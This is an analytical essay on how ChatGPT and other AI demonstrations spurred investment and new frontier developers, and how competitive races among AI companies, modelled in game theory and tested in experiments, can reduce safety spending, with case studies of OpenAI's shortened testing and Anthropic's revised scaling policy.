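A simple before-and-after comparison could misstate ChatGPT's effect on investment, because several other things happened around the time of its release. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion had come out earlier in 2022, and Microsoft was already funding OpenAI. Nvidia launched the H100, a much better AI chip, late that year, and GPT-4 followed within months. Epoch AI mentions ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100 together in its account of the sixfold growth in 2023. The comparison could therefore credit ChatGPT with the effects of GPT-4. It could also miss part of ChatGPT's effect,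 because central banks raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, which makes investors less keen on companies whose profits lie far in the future.

Even GPT-4's effect on share prices is hard to isolate. Eisfeldt and colleagues could not repeat their study for GPT-4's release because investors had known for months that it was coming. Their portfolio did make unusually large gains in early March 2023, just before the model came out. ChatGPT is a better test mainly because almost nobody expected it.

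The method that works for two weeks of share prices fails over the years in which companies build data centres. It compares groups that are more and less exposed to a change, which is valid only if both were on similar paths beforehand. Bertamini and colleagues tried four such comparisons of European countries, using annual data and taking ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the dividing line. In three of them, the countries' paths had already diverged before the release. The fourth, which looked at total employment growth, passed the test but showed no clear change afterwards.

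The computing power used to train frontier language models also began growing rapidly well before ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that it has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training uses 125 times as much computing power after three years, and better chips offset only part of the added cost. Without the customers and investors that ChatGPT attracted, developers might have been unable to sustain that growth.

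By a rough calculation, if chip sales had grown 2.5-fold in 2023, as they did in later years, the computing power sold per quarter at the end of that year would have been about 42% of what it actually was. The other 58% came from whatever made 2023 unusual, including GPT-4, the H100 and other factors as well as ChatGPT. ChatGPT's contribution could still be more than 58%, because growth without it might have been slower than 2.5-fold, both in 2023 and afterwards.

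The evidence suggests that ChatGPT caused most of the 5% gap that opened between more and less exposed companies in December 2022, but it is not enough to put a percentage on ChatGPT's share of the investment boom. A share near zero is hard to believe because Google reacted so suddenly and chip sales rose so sharply. A share near 100% is also implausible, since training was already growing and plans were already under way. ChatGPT probably caused a substantial part of the 2023 surge, if only by bringing forward spending that would have come later.

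ChatGPT's launch probably accounts for a smaller share of more recent spending, because investors have since had other reasons to put money into AI, such as rapid revenue growth. The combined revenues of leading AI companies grew more than ninefold over 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, when demand was growing fastest for AI that writes code and works as an agent.

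## New frontier developers founded after striking demonstrations

Some of the money invested after ChatGPT's release went to companies founded after it. A demonstration can help create a frontier developer in three ways. It may *inspire* founders to build something they now see is possible. It may bring *funding* to people who already wanted to build large models but could not afford the chips. Or it may lead to *departures*, when staff leave the company behind the demonstration because they disagree with its leaders or have realised how much investors will pay for their experience.

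A demonstration's effect depends on how it led to the new developer. Without the demonstration, a founder inspired by it would have done something else, and a founder short of money would have trained smaller models. A researcher who quarrelled with their employer might have left anyway, but would probably have had less money to start a rival.

The table lists the main cases, the route that probably mattered most in each, and how strong the evidence for that route is.

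| Developer | Preceding demonstration | Founders' stated aim | First large funding | Main route (evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2015 | DeepMind's game-playing AI, and its sale to Google in 2014 | AI that benefits humanity as a whole | $1 billion in pledges, 2015 | Inspiration, through fear of a rival (strong) |
| Anthropic, 2021 | GPT-3, which several founders had helped build | Careful development that other companies will copy | $124 million, May 2021 | Departure (strong) |
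| Moonshot AI, March 2023 | ChatGPT | AGI and a popular product | Over $1.3 billion during 2024 | Inspiration (strong) |
| Mistral AI, April 2023 | ChatGPT | Open models from a European company | €105 million, June 2023 | Funding (moderate) |
| DeepSeek, May 2023 | GPT-3, then ChatGPT | AGI, out of curiosity | Its parent fund's money; outside investors only in 2026 | Inspiration, more by GPT-3 than by ChatGPT (moderate) |
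| xAI, July 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | To understand the universe | $6 billion, May 2024 | Inspiration, through rivalry (moderate) |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Safe superintelligence and no other product | $1 billion, September 2024 | Departure (moderate) |
| Thinking Machines Lab, February 2025 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | AI that people can understand and customise | $2 billion, July 2025 | Departure (moderate) |
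| Ineffable Intelligence, early 2026 | AlphaGo, 2016 | Superintelligence, using the methods behind game-playing AI | Valuation of $5 billion by September 2026 | Departure (moderate) |
| Discovery Loop, August 2026 | No single one | AI for machine learning, science and engineering | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Departure (weak) |

### Fear of Google

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose AI had taught itself to play Atari games. Playing Atari games is harmless, but Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* suggests that DeepMind's success was probably a major reason for the founding of OpenAI.

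A private email from May 2015 supports this. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

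OpenAI's (2015) public announcement that December pointed to deep learning's results in recognising images and speech, and argued that the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. It didn't mention Google. The emails are better evidence of what motivated the founders, since they wrote them privately, before the company existed. Still, Altman wanted Musk's support and may have emphasised a fear he knew Musk had. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

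Commenters on the email collection disagreed about what would have happened otherwise. One argued that OpenAI could not have started without Musk, who backed it because he didn't trust Google's co-founder Larry Page with AGI. Another guessed that Musk would have found some objection to whoever was ahead. Musk's later behaviour fits the second view fairly well. He had hoped that OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google (Fortune, 2023), but he left on bad terms after a few years. He founded xAI to compete with OpenAI after ChatGPT had put it in the lead.

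### What ChatGPT changed

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, is the clearest case of a company inspired by ChatGPT. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, already had an AI start-up called Recurrent AI, which had raised nearly $100 million, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026). The encyclopedia article *Yang Zhilin* describes his trip to the United States the month after ChatGPT's release to learn more about it and recruit staff. Yang co-founded Moonshot in March 2023. Five investors in Recurrent AI have since alleged that he and a colleague began raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the waivers they needed, which, if true, suggests they were in a great hurry.

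Yang's idea came only partly from ChatGPT, however. He had published influential research on language models in 2019 and had worked on two large Chinese ones before 2022. In Caixin Global's account, he saw late 2022 as a turning point because good data, mature computing infrastructure and effective ways to train transformers had finally come together. Those conditions did not depend on ChatGPT's release, but the release proved that millions of people wanted a chatbot. *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* reports that Yang hoped to combine OpenAI's "techno-idealism" with the commercial approach of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

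Chinese investors seem to have drawn the same lesson. 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, was worth $1 billion within eight months, according to *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024). Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) cites a Chinese AI researcher's view that no team in China could have raised such sums for large models before ChatGPT showed how useful those models could be.

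Easier funding also explains Mistral's founding better than inspiration does. Its three founders had been building language models at DeepMind and Meta, so they probably didn't need a chatbot demonstration to convince them that the method worked. Their company raised €105 million when it was about four weeks old and had no product. Investors probably wouldn't have agreed to that a year earlier, though this can't be verified.

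ChatGPT may also have kept some companies out of the field. In May 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) observed that many Chinese start-ups were changing direction or retreating because large companies had entered. ChatGPT had drawn in those large companies too. A table of successful foundings omits the founders who gave up, so it overstates the effect on the number of developers.

### Chips before ChatGPT

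DeepSeek's founding is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. High-Flyer first built a supercomputer with 1,100 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, it invested 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) in a second one with around 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Very few companies in China had as many. A business partner of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, recalled hearing about the plan for a 10,000-chip cluster and said, "We didn't take him seriously" (Financial Times, quoted in Fortune, 2025).

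Liang told Yu that ChatGPT made the biggest impression on outsiders, while insiders had been shocked in 2012 by AlexNet, an image-recognition program that made far fewer mistakes than its competitors and revived interest in neural networks. He said it was clear after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing power. He said this in 2023, when claiming to have seen it early made him look good, but his earlier chip purchases are hard evidence that he had.

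Liang began hiring for the company that became DeepSeek in late 2022, when ChatGPT was taking off. The following spring High-Flyer announced a new research group that would "explore the essence of AGI" (quoted in Baptista), and in May it named the group DeepSeek. ChatGPT may therefore have affected when Liang started DeepSeek, and perhaps whether he made it a separate company, but it can't explain why he had the means to do so.

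Striking demonstrations did not at first bring DeepSeek outside investment. When Liang approached venture capitalists in 2023, they wanted products quickly, whereas he wanted to do research, so High-Flyer funded the company instead. Outside investors came in only in 2026, after DeepSeek's own models had impressed people around the world. Sinocism (2026) puts the total raised at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself.

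DeepSeek also did not present itself as a competitor in a race. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* noted that the company's mission statement mentioned curiosity but not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. But a developer's intentions matter less once its models are released. According to Caixin Global, Moonshot had been spending heavily on advertising and claimed 36 million monthly users by November 2024. DeepSeek's advances in early 2025 shifted investors' attention from user numbers back to model capability. Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and put its resources into the more ambitious K2. A demonstration can thus lead an existing company to compete at the frontier.

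DeepSeek's history also shows that a capability can lead to a new developer without being famous. GPT-3 reached programmers and researchers, not the general public, but it gave Liang enough reason for High-Flyer to buy chips. High-Flyer would have had the same reason if OpenAI had published its work on GPT-3 but withheld ChatGPT.

### Researchers who leave

Several of Anthropic's founders knew GPT-3 firsthand because they had built it. Dario Amodei, who led the research and is now Anthropic's chief executive, says they founded the company because of safety concerns. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a plan to reduce the risk from the whole industry, not only from Anthropic's own models, by building AI carefully. This is a founder's account of his own motives, and Hao describes a power struggle at OpenAI as well as a disagreement about safety. In either case, the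 founders were not responding to public excitement, since there was little in 2020.

GPT-3 did affect the timing. It confirmed that larger models were better, which meant the cost of reaching the frontier would keep rising. One of the people who left told Hao that this put the group "on a clock". Anthropic's first large investment, $124 million in May 2021, also fits the departure route better than the funding route, because Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about catastrophic risk from AI, led the round.

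Later departures differ from earlier ones because investors had become willing to pay enormous sums to back well-known researchers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, joined the board's brief attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He left the following May and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion with about ten employees and no product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, also before releasing anything. Investors could only have been paying for what these people had done at OpenAI. Sutskever's disagreement with Altman was public and serious, but he probably could not have raised $1 billion without ChatGPT's success.

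David Silver has since also left Google DeepMind, to start Ineffable Intelligence. He had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. AlphaGo had given Silver a reputation a decade earlier, but the company's funding came from an AI boom that began much later.

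Jeff Dean, who told Google's staff in December 2022 that chatbots weren't ready for a broad rollout, left to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced $1.2 billion from investors including Google's parent company, Alphabet, or about $28 million for each of the 43 people on the team. Dean does not mention any demonstration or quarrel with Google, so the case is weak evidence that either led him to found the company.

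Not all famous founders of new AI companies are researchers. *The 10 Hottest AI Startups of 2026 (So Far)* (Haranas, 2026) lists Prometheus, a new company from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos.

None of this makes a start-up a frontier developer. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would cover about eleven days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Dean writes that his team already runs experiments on a par with those of much larger organisations, but running experiments is much cheaper than training and serving a frontier model. Most companies founded after a demonstration will probably never do that, but the few that do matter most for catastrophic risk. They include Anthropic and xAI, both founded after OpenAI released GPT-3.

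### Why the number of developers matters

Agreements are harder to reach when there are more developers. Suppose a limit on how fast frontier developers improve their models takes effect only if all of them accept it. If each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, three developers will reach an agreement 73% of the time, but ten will only 35% of the time. The 90% figure is invented, and a real agreement might work without the smallest companies. But newcomers also have their own reasons to refuse. A company that is behind has more to gain from continuing to improve its models quickly, and a founder who left a rival in anger may not believe its promises.

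Since one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, the least cautious developer also matters more than the average one. This is a problem for founders who enter the field to make it safer. A careful new company raises the average level of care, but doesn't by itself make the least careful company more careful. To reduce the total risk, it has to change how other developers behave or take customers and researchers away from them.

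### Whether safety-minded founders help

OpenAI's founders also hoped to make AI safer. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that could endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI has published. Hagy (2023) later described Altman and Musk as racing each other to build superintelligence because both thought AI could wipe out humanity. A founder who fears a careless rival has a reason to start another company, and the next founder may think that company is careless too. Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab all have founders who came from OpenAI.

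Amodei's answer is what he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, shares its risk analyses with the public, and attracts researchers by behaving responsibly, which pushes competitors to match it. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

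He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has at times given up revenue or much of its lead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic runs two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and draws other companies into both. He thinks the second race does not make up for the first, because he considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" woefully inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent, but less powerfully. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling slightly behind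 and how much the field would then slow down, neither of which they estimate.

Some evidence suggests that competitors do copy safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. But the British government was then asking companies for safety policies ahead of its AI summit, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. A published policy is also easier to copy than a decision to give up revenue.

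Anthropic's founders affected the race before they started the company. In 2020 Amodei and several future co-founders published research on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves predictably as its developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). They then published GPT-3, which showed how much a very large model could do. GPT-3 persuaded Liang to buy chips in bulk, so people who later founded a company for the sake of safety helped inspire a competitor they had no influence over.

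They may have thought that someone else would soon do the same work. Google had invented the transformer and had more computing power than OpenAI. Yet Hao reports that Dean urged Google after GPT-3 to pool its resources and train one giant model, and that its leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. That suggests that without OpenAI, the work could have been delayed by years rather than months.

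Some commenters on the OpenAI emails argue that OpenAI's founders should have stayed out of the race. They say DeepMind had no real competition in 2015, and that trying to join the race and steer it made matters much worse. Staying out would have been dangerous too, because it would have left one company in control of a very powerful technology, which Musk and Altman said they feared. But the charge of adding to the race is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic, because OpenAI gave DeepMind its first serious rival, while Anthropic entered a field where OpenAI and Google were already competing and held back its first chatbot until after ChatGPT was out.

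## How rivalry lowers spending on safety

Even a careful developer may do less safety work once it has a rival, because testing and safeguards take time that the rival can use to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. In the model, teams may accept a high chance of disaster even though all would be better off if they all stayed safe.

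### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its skill at building AI. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI matters.

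Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The larger µ is, the more teams tend to differ in capability, and the less often cutting corners changes who wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. With an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

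Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety to 0.99 raises its chance to about 51%, a gain worth about 0.01 to the team. But it now faces a 1% chance of disaster if it wins, which happens about half the time, so the added risk takes away only about 0.005. The team therefore lowers its safety, and its rival does the same.

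The teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.5. Half of all victories would now end in disaster, so raising the chance of winning by another percentage point is worth only 0.005, which is no more than the team loses by cutting safety further. Neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but there is now a 50% chance of disaster.

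With n teams, the safety level they settle on is µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

The outcome changes if the teams know more. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. Team A wins with a safety level of 0.35, so the chance of disaster is 65%.

If both teams know both capabilities, B can undercut A on safety. With a safety level of 0.3, A would have a score of 0.4, and B could beat that by lowering its own safety to just under 0.1. B would do so, since a small chance of success is better than certain defeat. To prevent this, A lowers its safety to 0.2, which is the gap between the two capabilities divided by enmity. B could then draw level only by taking no precautions at all, which would gain it nothing. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

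### More teams, less enmity, more information

The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
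| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, each of five teams has only a one in five chance of winning, so it is less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness than if there were two teams. But a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by just as much.

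However, more teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. In the last two rows, the risk falls from 3.0% to 1.3%. When every team knows all the capabilities, the risk instead rises from 9.7% to 22%, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival when there are more teams.

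Lowering enmity or raising µ never makes the race more dangerous but surprisingly, giving teams more information can. The race is safest when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. With low enmity and a small µ, the race is safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own, but with a larger µ it is more dangerous.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. A striking demonstration reduces that ignorance, so in their model it could increase the danger even if it attracted no new teams.

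### The assumptions behind the results

The model depends heavily on the assumption that any increase in safety slows development. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion page, objected that teams have some incentive to make AI safe because their systems have to work in the real world. RLHF, for example, made chatbots both better behaved and more useful. The model applies better to precautions that customers never see, such as an extra month of testing whether an AI will help with bioweapons.

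Armstrong and colleagues also assume that there is one race with one winner, and that no government or contract constrains the teams. But Ord argues in an unpublished article, *AI races*, that a race to very low safety is unlikely because companies have better options, such as an enforceable agreement to publish their safety research.

The model also assumes that teams care as much about avoiding a disaster as about winning, which makes it too optimistic, because a real company might bear only a small part of the harm it causes. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts, though the reasons behind them could still apply to real companies.

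Teams in this model also choose their safety level only once, so they can't reward a rival for holding back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

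If the risk from advancing AI is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leading firm advances only so far, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At levels in between, either pattern can persist. This is a reason to hope that companies will slow down as AI becomes more dangerous. But the firms consider only the profits they would lose, so they might race at a level of risk that the public would not accept.

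Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, conclude that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy may therefore help when teams make a single choice but hurt when they are trying to maintain mutual restraint.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a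 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

Winners who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback that wiped out all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had made three unsafe moves out of nine had a 20% chance of a setback.

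The rules made unsafe moves tempting even in the 90% group. If both players made nine safe moves, they would tie with 59 points each. A player who swapped one safe move for an unsafe one would win outright and could expect about 99 points after allowing for the setback risk, while the other player would get fewer than 9. But if both players made only unsafe moves, each could expect only about 7 points.

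Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how many unsafe moves they made. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the share of unsafe moves after the first round was 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. It was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

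They then explored the data for other patterns, using a statistical method that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe move, which are the chance that a move is unsafe divided by the chance that it isn't. Raising 2.718 to the power of one of the method's coefficients gives a multiplier for the odds.

When an opponent had made an unsafe move in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe move were multiplied by about 1.83 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Being one step further ahead multiplied the odds by 0.74 (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), which would lower a 50% chance to 43%. The p-values are the chances of seeing patterns at least this strong if there were no real effect.

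The second result is fragile. It held only when both players had just played safely. Leaders who had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another, so the experiment's title is too sweeping. The result also lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded players' first moves.

The response to opponents is more convincing, but it may be smaller than it looks. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that allows for some pairs playing more unsafely throughout. In that analysis, the coefficient fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057), which multiplies the odds by only 1.33.

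Researchers who search for patterns after their predictions fail are more likely to find some that arose by chance, so these results need confirming in a new experiment. The experiment also didn't assign players' earlier moves at random, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. And every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself makes people less careful.

Generalizing from these volunteers to AI companies is even harder. The volunteers played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, whereas a company has executives and lawyers, and a reputation to protect. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe would hurt many people who had no say. The experiment still makes it more plausible that people copy a rival's risky behaviour even when both would do better by staying safe.

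### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to check its models for safety from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* gives the times as six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

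These articles all draw on the same Financial Times report, so they are not independent evidence. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the original reporters spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. The report described fewer resources and less thorough testing, as well as shorter tests, while OpenAI was hurrying to release new models and keep its lead. Shorter tests alone would not show that testing got worse, since software can automate some tests and a small update may need less checking than a new model. The report fits the model's prediction fairly well, but it doesn't show how much of the cut was due to competition.

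### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic gave competition as a reason for weakening a safety commitment. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this pledge.

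The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators.

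The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. At first, the clause allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version of the policy, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

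In the 2026 version, Anthropic still promised delays in two situations. If it had a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it would hold back until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. If all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures, it would delay as needed to match them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation in which the leader takes the fewest precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

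In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed slow government action as well as competition, along with tests that could not settle whether a model had become dangerous. Some of the protections it might have needed were also beyond any one company. For example, it cited RAND's judgment that the highest standard of security against theft was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund explain that the old policy could also have backfired, because the prospect of a costly pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

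Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, including protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It weakened its promises about future models before it faced the situation it feared. The change is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects competition to make safety harder to afford, but not that its spending on safety had fallen.

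Opinions differ on how much harm the change did. Williams and Freund were critical at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders considered the change a broken commitment, and that some no longer believed any AI company's safety promises. If rivals also stop believing such promises, they will find it harder to agree to slow down together.

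### What experts expect from competition

Saeri and colleagues describe much the same problem as Anthropic in their 2025 expert survey. A developer that restricts dangerous capabilities, or protects its models from theft, bears the whole delay itself, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Experts also said that race pressure and the advantages of moving first contribute to the most severe risks.

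The experts' average estimate of the chance that competition leads to a catastrophe by 2030 fell from 16.6% to 7% when they assumed that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This was one of the largest falls among the 24 risks. The researchers did not specify which efforts, so the experts may have been imagining quite different policies.

The estimates for competition also come from only part of the survey's panel of 272. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in competition. Just nine of the 272 worked at frontier AI companies, so few could have seen from the inside how such a company trades safety against speed. Specialists in a risk also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts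 take competition seriously than that the 16.6% estimate is accurate.

### Racing to the top

Competition can also make companies more careful, which is the idea behind Amodei's "Race to the Top". He thinks customers and the media, as well as recruits, sometimes reward responsible companies. He accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real", but considers the Race to the Top a powerful way to counteract it.

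A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much a good reputation could matter. Suppose a team's good reputation attracts customers and recruits who make up for half the speed it loses to safety, so that its score is c − s/2. In the first example, where neither team knows any capabilities, both now choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero. But if teams A and B know each other's capabilities, A raises its safety level only from 0.2 to 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A good reputation therefore helps much less when a rival is close behind and both teams know it.

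After Anthropic adopted its first policy, 11 other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic says some companies now also use automated filters against bioweapons much like its own. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. These requirements partly build on the voluntary frameworks, so Anthropic's example may have affected even companies that would never have followed it voluntarily.

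There is less evidence that companies copy expensive precautions. Anthropic introduced the pledge to pause and then dropped it, partly because it did not expect rivals to make the same pledge. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use that decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return.

Customers also reward some kinds of safety more than others. They noticed when Bard and Bing made mistakes, which gave Google and Microsoft a reason to make their chatbots more reliable. A bank choosing a chatbot will care whether it leaks account details. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for a developer that can protect its models from theft by a foreign government, because the bank would get the same service either way.

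Amodei's account of recruitment is plausible, but it rests on his recollection of what rivals did after losing candidates to Anthropic. In the same essay, he also calls for laws that would require audits and limit how fast frontier AI improves, so he doesn't rely on the Race to the Top alone.

In the spirit of the Race to the Top, Anthropic's 2026 policy did promise a serious effort to match any competitor that found a significantly better way to reduce a major risk. The promise applied only if this would take no more effort or money than the competitor had spent, and Anthropic would not necessarily delay a model to do it.

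## What a demonstration tells rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams sometimes take more risks when they know more about each other. Real companies learn much of this from what their rivals release or announce. They can find out that a capability is possible, roughly how to build it, whether customers want it, and how far ahead the leader is.

A company may start work on a hard problem merely because it hears that someone else has made progress. Even without details of the method, such a rumour can make the problem seem worth attempting. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

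OpenAI's published work on GPT-3 also gave rivals a rough idea of the method, which was to make a familiar kind of model much larger. Once a model is public, rivals can learn from its answers too. *America First*, an essay about slowing down American AI, mentions the argument that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to copying public American models.

Test results help rivals judge how far ahead a developer is. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, for example, it published benchmark scores that other developers could compare with their own.

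A demonstration's effect on a rival depends on what the rival already knows. Google knew how to build a chatbot, so it mainly learned from ChatGPT's release how many people would want one. A start-up with no language model of its own could have learned more from the same release.

### Leads that spur and leads that discourage

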